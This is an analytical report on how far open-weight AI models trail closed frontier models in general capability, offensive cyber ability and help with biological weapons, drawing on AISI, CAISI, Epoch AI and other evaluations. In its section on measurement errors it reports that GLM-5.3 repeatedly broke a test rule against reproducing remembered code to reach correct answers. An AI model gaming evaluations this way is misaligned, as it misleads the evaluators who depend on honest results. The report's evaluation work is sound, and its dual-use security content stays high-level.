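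The two software tests are the fairest pair to compare, because both involve long programming tasks and neither is close to saturated. V4 Pro was 5 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 behind on the private one. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 by more on the private test (19 points) than on the public one (12 points). GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6 and no better than V4 Pro, although Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

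A broader count supports the same conclusion. It measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score on a benchmark, such as 40%, to when an open-weight model does. Repeating this at intervals of five percentage points on 17 benchmarks gives about 110 lags. In spring 2026 they were roughly 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. Because not every benchmark covers every important model, Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the decisions about which lags to trust, and people overruled some of them.

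Private tests also have faults, and most of them make the lag look longer. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use a copy of the model on another company's servers, which may run it slightly worse. They also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early score. Some of the questions are not fully private either. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and closed models receive the ARC questions through their developers' own services, so any leak would favour closed models. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro on rented hardware under its own control. It first reproduced DeepSeek's published result on one benchmark, so a badly configured copy is unlikely to explain the eight-month lag it found.

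Epoch AI reached a similar figure in September 2026 with a test that few developers are likely to have prepared for. It showed models 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and asked them about the assembly. Open-weight models were about seven months behind. Six to eight months is therefore a better estimate than two to four months for the lag in general capability in the first half of 2026.

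### Whether the gap has narrowed since DeepSeek R1

Open-weight models were clearly catching up before 2025. They took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, and Epoch estimated in 2024 that they lagged by about a year. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, the first strong open-weight reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). It came only four months after o1-preview introduced the method, and many people concluded that the gap was closing for good.

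Artificial Analysis's index supports them, showing that the lag fell from 9.8 months for V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. So do Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that no single set of benchmarks suits the whole period, so they divide it into three eras and use separate tests for each: early scaling, reasoning, and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). An era begins when a closed developer makes an advance, and the gap shrinks as others work out how to copy it. In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model, o1-preview. In the agent era, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 overtook the first closed model, Opus 4.5, in 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues describe the catch-up time as halving with each era.

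Three eras are weak evidence that the catch-up time keeps halving, and the last result depends on which model is chosen to start the era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because most experts consider it the first reliable agent, though GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, scored better on their tests. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so measured from that model, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. Their composite score also puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, above Anthropic's Fable 5, but they say they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software Anthropic has built around its model and largely to the limits of benchmarks, especially public ones that developers can train for.

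Applying $D - T$ to Epoch's May table gives a different history.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First closed match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-preview | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.9 | o1 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, new version | May 2025 | 142.2 | o1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, new version | July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 |
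| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |

Every lag after R1 is longer than R1's. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, from early April 2026, would add a lag of 8.0 months, but the table leaves its type of access blank. The count over 17 benchmarks also shows that the gap was smallest around R1 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. The agreement between public and private tests is useful because the two groups share no benchmarks. More aggressive training for public tests could hide a widening gap on those tests, but it is unlikely to create one.

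R1 is a poor baseline, though. Its lag is only 1.1 months because its ECI score was just high enough that the first closed model to match it was the full o1, which OpenAI had released 34 days earlier. On several other benchmarks, R1 passed only levels that o1-preview had reached, which makes the lag 4.3 months. In Cloutier and colleagues' tests, R1 scored 12 points below the first closed reasoning model, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with the new version in May. Without R1, the ECI lags range from three to eight months, with no steady trend.

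The case for narrowing has the same weakness, because it depends on where the trend starts. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 25 days apart, but the lag falls steeply if the trend starts from V3's 9.8 months on the Artificial Analysis index and rises if it starts from R1's 1.1 months on ECI. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolates the falling trend to the date when the lag would reach zero. That date has passed, and open-weight models are still some months behind.

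Longer safety testing by closed developers would also shorten measured lags, since $T$ is a release date. Cloutier and colleagues reject this explanation for the shorter catch-up times. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Mythos, assuming that its training ended in mid-February and counting to the release of Fable 5. The delay for GPT-4 was 218 days. Such delays are therefore not new, but a delay of almost four months is still large relative to a lag of five months.

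The evidence does not support the claim that the lag has narrowed steadily since R1, and it only weakly supports the claim that it has widened. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. This description fits the figures better than either trend.

Scores from targeted training still matter for warning time. A model trained hard for a coding benchmark does become good at that kind of coding, even if its general ability is months behind. If a dangerous task resembles what developers train for, the shorter lags on public tests may be more realistic than the lag in general capability. The general lag is therefore only a first estimate, and each dangerous ability needs to be measured separately.

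## Measuring the lag in cyberattack capability

A model's hacking ability can differ greatly from its general score. Kimi K3 outperformed Fable 5 in Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but when British and American government testers gave it 41 known flaws in browser software, it never built an exploit that could run code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41.

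A general index averages many skills, and a developer can improve one of them far more than the rest. Axios reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments specifically to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. Such training can shorten the lag in hacking capability by months while barely changing a model's general score.

The cyber lag can be shorter or longer than the general lag, so no fixed correction converts one into the other. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capability but with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber. By that measure, its lag was about two months shorter in cyber. Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for cyber than for general capability, though for different models.

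### How testers measure hacking ability

The simplest tests are short tasks that each need one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of the 70 it used to compare open and closed models, 18 suit a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. CAISI's CTF-Archive is a similar test with 285 difficult puzzles from a teaching platform at Arizona State University.

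AISI's experts build simulated networks with planted weaknesses, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can sustain a long attack. Short tasks do not show this. The best-known range is "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

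ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests a single skill, building exploits, in much more depth. It uses 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test software runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points for what it achieves, from reproducing a crash to taking full control over what the program executes, and gives no points for only describing an attack.

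A fourth method converts results into hours of human work. Testers record how long skilled people take to complete each task, fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, and read off the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI's July 2026 study compared these two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. Each model had five attempts at each of the 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models from four months earlier. It did so at all four levels of difficulty, but there were only eight expert tasks, so the result at that level is weak evidence by itself. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

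Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan coherent. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was behind the best closed models in hacking.

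AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. That figure fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag. If V4-Pro could not match a second-rank model from seven months earlier, it was more than seven months behind the frontier on the cyber range.

The same study reports a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That figure comes from internal tests, and AISI does not name the models. The lag has probably narrowed, but it is uncertain by how much, because the two ranges overlap and the newer one covers only two models.

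The models differ more in price than in skill. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. At those prices, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the cost of one Opus 4.5 run. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so its actual costs may have differed.

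CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 supports the shorter end of AISI's estimate. CAISI used ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and two older cyber benchmarks, and also found that the closest closed equivalent was Opus 4.6. The two institutes therefore agree on a lag of about four months, despite using largely different tasks. The best closed models were well ahead by then. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview (71% against 66%), but GLM-5.2 was again behind all three closed models, with 39%.

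*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of work by Lyptus Research, reports that GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. That lag is in the middle of AISI's range. The study covered 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, ranging from terminal commands that take a person seconds to problems that take more than six hours. The best closed models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, had time horizons of just over three hours. The study also found that horizons had recently been doubling every 5.7 months, so GLM-5's would have been roughly half as long as those of the best closed models.

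### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the next open-weight model after GLM-5.2 that might repeat the jump AISI had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Moonshot released it as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly before the weights came out and found that it had made only part of that jump.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while two closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten runs.

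The joint assessment gives no lag in months, but its results allow a rough estimate. K3 was better than GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from February, and worse than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The first closed model as good as K3 therefore appeared between February and 7 April, so K3's lag on 27 July was between about three and a half and six months. This estimate is weaker than the one for GLM-5.2 because K3's hosting arrangements limited the tests the institutes could run, and their overall cyber score for K3 comes from ExploitBench alone.

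### Conflicting results for GLM-5.3

A month later GLM-5.3 did repeat much of the jump, at least in building exploits. How much depends on whose results one reads.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic counted successful exploits over 410 attempts. They also cite CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports the scores Z.ai published in August. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench in October, and the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) lists the institute's score alongside those of Z.ai and CAISI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the result on Epoch AI's cyber index. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*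 (2026) describes the 13 simulated attacks, modelled on real incidents, that Irregular used.

The last column of the table is counted back from 28 August, when the weights came out, except in Epoch AI's row, which gives Epoch AI's own figure.

| Tester | Measure | GLM-5.3 | Closed comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | CyberGym | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | None |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | At least 2.6 |
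| Z.ai | ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | At least 2.6 |
| Anthropic | Successes in 410 exploit attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 | 4.7 |
| Japan's institute | ExploitBench, one attempt per flaw | 52% | Opus 4.8: 33% | – |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts | About 61% | – | – |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index | – | Closed frontier at an earlier date | 6 to 7 |
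| Irregular | Simulated attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-5.2 | Up to about 8.5 |

Much of the conflict comes from comparing GLM-5.3 with different closed models. Z.ai compared it with Mythos 5, from June, which was clearly better at building exploits. Anthropic compared it with the April model, and the two differed by 6 successes in 410 attempts. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would often produce a difference that size. The results are compatible, and together they put GLM-5.3 close to the closed frontier of April and well behind the closed frontier of June.

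The three ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 also conflict less than they seem to. Z.ai's 54% and the Japanese institute's 52% are almost the same. CAISI's 61% counts the best of three attempts at each flaw, which raises the score. CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57% in July, but its report does not mention keeping the best of several attempts, so the higher score for GLM-5.3 does not show that the open-weight model had overtaken Mythos Preview.

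The CyberGym result differs from the others because CyberGym measures a different skill. Baptista and Chen (2026) describe it as a test of whether a model can review code, identify flaws and confirm that they are real. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and tests whether it can turn that flaw into an attack. Open-weight models have been much closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern in June. Two security companies found it level with leading American models at finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). On ExploitBench, it scored little more than half as much as Opus 4.8. A lag based only on finding flaws would have been close to zero for both models, even though closed models were still months ahead at exploiting them.

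CyberGym may not be a good measure of finding flaws, because the flaws it uses are already known, and noze argues that it measures something other than discovery. The CyberGym paper also reports a search for new flaws that produced 759 crashes, of which manual checks confirmed only 9 as previously unknown vulnerabilities. A model that produces many crashes can still leave most of the work to a person.

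Epoch AI's figure is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. A lag of six to seven months would mean that GLM-5.3, at its release, matched the closed frontier of around February, when Opus 4.6 was released. But AISI and CAISI had already found GLM-5.2 as good as Opus 4.6, and GLM-5.3 is far better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. One possible explanation is that Epoch AI's broader index gives less weight to exploit building, the skill that improved most. Another is that Epoch AI counted the lag up to 16 October, when it published the figure, rather than up to GLM-5.3's release. Its general estimate in May did include the time that passes between open-weight releases. Mythos Preview was 6.3 months old in mid-October, so Epoch AI and Anthropic would agree if the lag were counted this way.

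Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that resemble a cyber range, in which the model has to choose a route into a network, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne notes that it still trailed the leading models. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is only at the start of that progression, it is about eight and a half months behind. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 also showed a longer lag on ranges than on short tasks, so the difference between the two kinds of test is probably real.

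The lag therefore depends on the type of attack. A company that makes browsers should plan on less than five months, because building exploits is the damaging skill in which open-weight models have come closest to closed frontier models. For a model that carries out a whole intrusion by itself, seven months or more is a reasonable estimate, but the evidence is much thinner. Press coverage tends to treat these two skills as one. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) uses a broad label in its headline, while *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) keeps to what Anthropic measured.

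### Errors that lengthen or shorten the measured lag

Testers can easily underestimate what an open-weight model can do. In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, below the 2.80 that GLM-5.2 had scored. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 flaws, so it could not earn points for anything it had built for them. The institute then changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, including whether it passed earlier reasoning back to the model. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37.

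On 2 October the institute had reported that advanced exploit-building ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. If it had accepted the first run, it would have confirmed that conclusion with a model that could take control of V8 through 8 of the 41 flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. The low score stood out only because a predecessor had done better, and without that comparison a tester could easily have published it.

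With GLM-5.2, CAISI took the same precautions as with V4-Pro and used the developer's recommended settings for keeping earlier reasoning. It reproduced Z.ai's scores on science and mathematics tests, but these need only a single answer to each question, so they could miss a fault that appears only when a model uses tools over hundreds of steps. AISI says its own set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Attackers can make that effort, and they can also retrain the model because they have its weights. Z.ai itself retrained GLM-5.2 to make GLM-5.3, whose added ability a July test of GLM-5.2 could not have revealed.

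The token limit matters too. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed it ten million tokens instead of two million. At the study's own rate of progress, that increase is worth

$$5.7 \times \log_2\frac{10.5}{3.1} \approx 10 \text{ months},$$

almost twice the measured lag. Some of it probably comes from a second chance, because Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. A comparison at equal budgets is safer. When AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

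For an attacker with a fixed budget, however, the lag is shorter than in tests that fix the number of tokens. GLM-5.3 needed more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach the first stage of an ExploitBench exploit, an average of 11.3 million, but at $3.70 it cost about half as much. The Japanese institute spent an estimated $679 on all 41 flaws.

A model's memory of its training data can also make the lag look too short. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, which it could compare with the altered version. The rules did not forbid this. In separate tests, Irregular forbade the model to reproduce remembered code, but it repeatedly reached correct answers by doing so. This rule-breaking is the cheating that Pogorelec's title refers to. Using remembered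 code casts doubt on GLM-5.3's scores for finding flaws, but not on its results in the three simulated attacks, which were a different test.

Irregular saw closed models use remembered code as well, so the effect on the lag depends on whether remembering helps open-weight or closed models more. It may help open-weight models more because they come out later, so their developers can train them on analyses of known flaws that were unpublished when the earlier closed models were in training. This could affect ExploitBench results because the benchmark's flaws, their fixes and some finished exploits are public. The Japanese institute could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had worked out its exploits or partly remembered them.

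ExploitBench also tests V8 outside the browser, without the sandbox that normally contains an attack, so a full score does not mean a model can take over a computer. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows that GLM-5.3 has since passed a more realistic test, which used complete releases of Firefox.

Ranges have a more serious flaw, because nobody defends them. AISI's ranges have no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and their builders make sure they can be completed. AISI also has far fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the range results as weaker evidence. The lack of defenders inflates the scores of both open and closed models, so it may distort the measured lag less than the scores themselves. It would make the lag wrong only if either open or closed models were better at staying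 hidden, which none of these tests measures.

A low success rate also limits an attacker more when defenders are watching. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten runs. If each run independently has the same chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$, which for $p = 0.1$ reaches 90% after 22 runs. An attacker building exploits on a private machine can retry unnoticed, so the best of several attempts is a fair measure of exploit-building ability. Inside a company's network, any failed attempt could alert the security staff.

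## Measuring the lag in help with biological weapons

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that a new model might help people make biological weapons, a year before closed developers gave such warnings about hacking. The lag in biology is much harder to measure. Neither company had established that its model had the dangerous ability, and there appears to be no public estimate of how many months open-weight models trail closed ones in it.

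### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard than it had applied to any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the standard is meant to make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. Anthropic added classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons-related answers in real time to limit misuse, and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights.

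Anthropic's policy requires this standard when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability or when the company cannot show that the model is well below it. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and that it might remove them if later tests were reassuring. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons.

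OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated it as "High capability" in biology, a category for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and called its decision precautionary. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp", and it reasoned that successive small improvements would eventually push a model over the threshold. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who was unsure whether the agent could help a novice in this way but thought releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI repeated the precautionary wording for GPT-5 in August.

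The two companies made these announcements when they could no longer rule out a danger, which may not be when the danger began. The dangerous ability might have appeared with o3 in April 2025, if OpenAI's earlier models were close to having it, or it might not have existed in any model that year. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the agent for OpenAI, judged it roughly as capable as o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten such questions, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5.

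### Trials with novices

Anthropic's strongest evidence came from an exercise in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Opus 4 scored much higher and contained far fewer critical errors. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, had found no significant difference.

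Someone with a good plan must still do the laboratory work. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no benefit from Claude, though all the participants did surprisingly well on the fairly basic tasks. It then co-sponsored a larger trial, apparently the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

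Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models had their safety classifiers turned off and included Opus 4, which had prompted Anthropic's warning.

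Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

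The trial makes a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 unlikely, but it cannot exclude a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and some of their volunteers hardly used the models. Newer models may help more. Hong and colleagues also note, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* among other works, that researchers have barely studied how benchmark scores translate into laboratory performance.

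The trial included no open-weight models because the organisers blocked models from all other developers. It therefore gives a weak estimate of how much the closed models of 2025 could help a novice, and it does not show when open-weight models could help as much.

### Open-weight models on biology tests

The best-known public measure is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions, some with images, about what to do when virology experiments go wrong. eWeek reported the scores from April 2025. Experts answering questions in their own specialities, with internet access, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, the open-weight DeepSeek R1 38.6% and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%.

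An open-weight model was therefore well above the expert average a month before Anthropic's warning. Among the closed models eWeek lists, o3 was the first to match R1's score, and it came out almost three months after R1, so taken literally the lag was negative. That result is unreliable, partly because R1 reads only text and so may have taken only the questions without images. It does show that beating experts on this test cannot be the level that worried the two companies. OpenAI's own tests support this. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, even the much older GPT-4o beat the average expert, and ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors.

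Closed models have since improved. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.5 that scored 52.0% on the VCT, higher than every expert who had taken it. Most public evidence on newer open-weight models covers whether they answer dangerous questions, not whether their answers are right.

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked 52 models 398 questions that they think a model should refuse, repeating each question ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the time. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest refusal rate, at 47.1%, compared with 33.4% for GLM-5.2 and 5.6% for DeepSeek V3.1. Some closed models were also permissive. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9% to 12% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Opus 4 but without its stricter protections, refused 28.1%. Developers of closed models can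 change refusal rates quickly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 28 percentage points within weeks.

CAISI found the same contrast with its own private questions. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether models answered and how detailed their answers were, but not accuracy. Marshall and colleagues likewise treat their results as an upper limit on access to information, since a model that gives a confident wrong answer counts as having answered. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a test in which models' refusals were also a poor guide to the danger of their output, as measured by risk scores for the protein sequences they generated.

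These results only partly establish the arrival date. Open-weight models have no effective safeguards on whatever biological ability they have, but the extent of that ability remains mostly unmeasured in public. The most direct statement is from the safety non-profit SaferAI, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks and reported that it refused none of them. A combined estimate of "a few months" for both domains is too vague to give a date, but it suggests that open-weight models are not years behind in biology.

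### Inferring a date from general capability

Without a direct measurement, one could estimate the lag from general capability scores. Opus 4 scores 143.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first open-weight model to score higher was the new version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with 145.8, on 25 July 2025. If help with biology rises with general ability, open-weight models took 64 days to reach the level at which Anthropic issued its warning.

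Error in the scores alone could change this estimate considerably. In Epoch AI's table, the confidence interval runs from 140.4 to 150.4 for Opus 4 and from 142.3 to 153.0 for Qwen3, so the two mostly overlap. The models' order is probably less doubtful than the overlap suggests, because their scores share some error, as in the Kimi K2.6 example. But the May version of DeepSeek R1 came out six days after Opus 4 and scored only 1.2 points lower. A slightly higher score for R1 would have cut the estimate from 64 days to six.

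The choice of closed model matters even more. OpenAI's warning concerned an agent at roughly o3's level on many tasks, and o3 scores 147.3, well above Opus 4. Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to pass that score, on 27 January 2026, 194 days after OpenAI's warning and 286 days after o3's release. The same method therefore gives a lag of anywhere from two months to more than nine, depending on which precautionary judgment starts the count.

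The weakest step is inferring a model's ability in biology from its general ability. Developers of open-weight models compete on coding and mathematics, and few have a commercial reason to train for virology, so their models' general scores may overstate how much the models can help with it. Developers can also filter dangerous biology out of the training data with little effect on general scores. Among the closed models in SecureBio's results, Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the molecular biology questions Opus 4 was willing to answer, although GPT-5.5 is almost 15 points higher on Epoch's general index. Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions, and the ones it answered may have been easier, but this result would be unlikely if the index predicted ability in biology well.

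The 64-day figure therefore illustrates the method and is not a measured lag. Open-weight models had probably reached the 2025 level by mid-2026. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out almost seven months after Opus 4. GLM-5.2 could still be below Opus 4 in biology only if its lag there exceeded a year, about twice its general lag. A health ministry should not count on this, although it is possible given how well Opus 4 did on SecureBio's questions.

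### Why biology is harder to observe than hacking

Nobody can responsibly test whether a model's advice produces a biological weapon, whereas a tester can run an exploit and see within minutes whether it works. Researchers therefore use substitutes such as written questions, planning exercises and harmless laboratory tasks. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that even these are difficult to design because much of laboratory work consists of interpreting ambiguous results, often by eye, using knowledge that people pass on in conversation and seldom write down.

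Few of the substitutes allow a comparison between developers. Epoch AI found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders could easily compare only these evaluations across companies and over time, because the companies published too little about the others. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help an attacker. SecureBio keeps its tests on high-risk pathogens private, and Marshall and colleagues release their data only on request to organisations with a record in AI safety. Publishing the questions would also let developers train their models for them.

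Safeguards hide the ability of closed models too. Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens. A tester who counted those refusals as wrong answers would make the closed model look weak and the lag look short, or even negative.

The path from advice to harm is also much longer than in hacking. An attacker needs materials, equipment, practical skill and persistence, and a wrong detail can seriously set back the work. Seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI judged that its mistakes could delay even semi-experienced people by months. They saw the most benefit for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, a group that none of these trials studied. Models may therefore be able to help trained people well before they can help the novices in OpenAI's definition.

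Finally, there are too few attempted biological attacks to learn from. Criminals attack computers every day, so a change in their methods eventually becomes visible. Biological attacks are attempted so rarely that several years without one would be consistent both with models that give no help and with models that double an attacker's chance of success.

### Evidence that would date the arrival

The quickest way to find the arrival date would be to repeat the tests behind the 2025 warnings. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent with their safeguards off, and then to each leading open-weight model released since. They would first train away the open-weight models' refusals and give them search and software tools, as a capable attacker would. OpenAI did similar work before releasing gpt-oss, when it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible. The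 arrival date would be the release date of the first open-weight model to match the closed ones across the whole set of tasks. Evaluators could publish that date without revealing the questions, but they would need Anthropic and OpenAI to provide the old models without safeguards.

Anthropic's planning exercise would be a useful second test if it added a group that used an open-weight model. The exercise takes two days and involves real people, though it still provides little evidence about laboratory skill.

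A laboratory trial would give the most convincing evidence but take the longest. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, a trial needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Showing that an open-weight model helps as much as a closed one could take even more people. Hong and colleagues' trial began on 26 June 2025, and its results appeared almost eight months later, on 18 February 2026. Kimi K2.5 had passed o3's general score three weeks before the results appeared.

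## Forecasting how long the next lag will be

Defenders need to forecast how long open-weight models will take to match a new capability. The easiest method is to extend the trend, but this failed in 2026.

### A line that reached zero

The lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. In mid-2026 Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, fitted a straight line to it that reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that day Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on a related Artificial Analysis index. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

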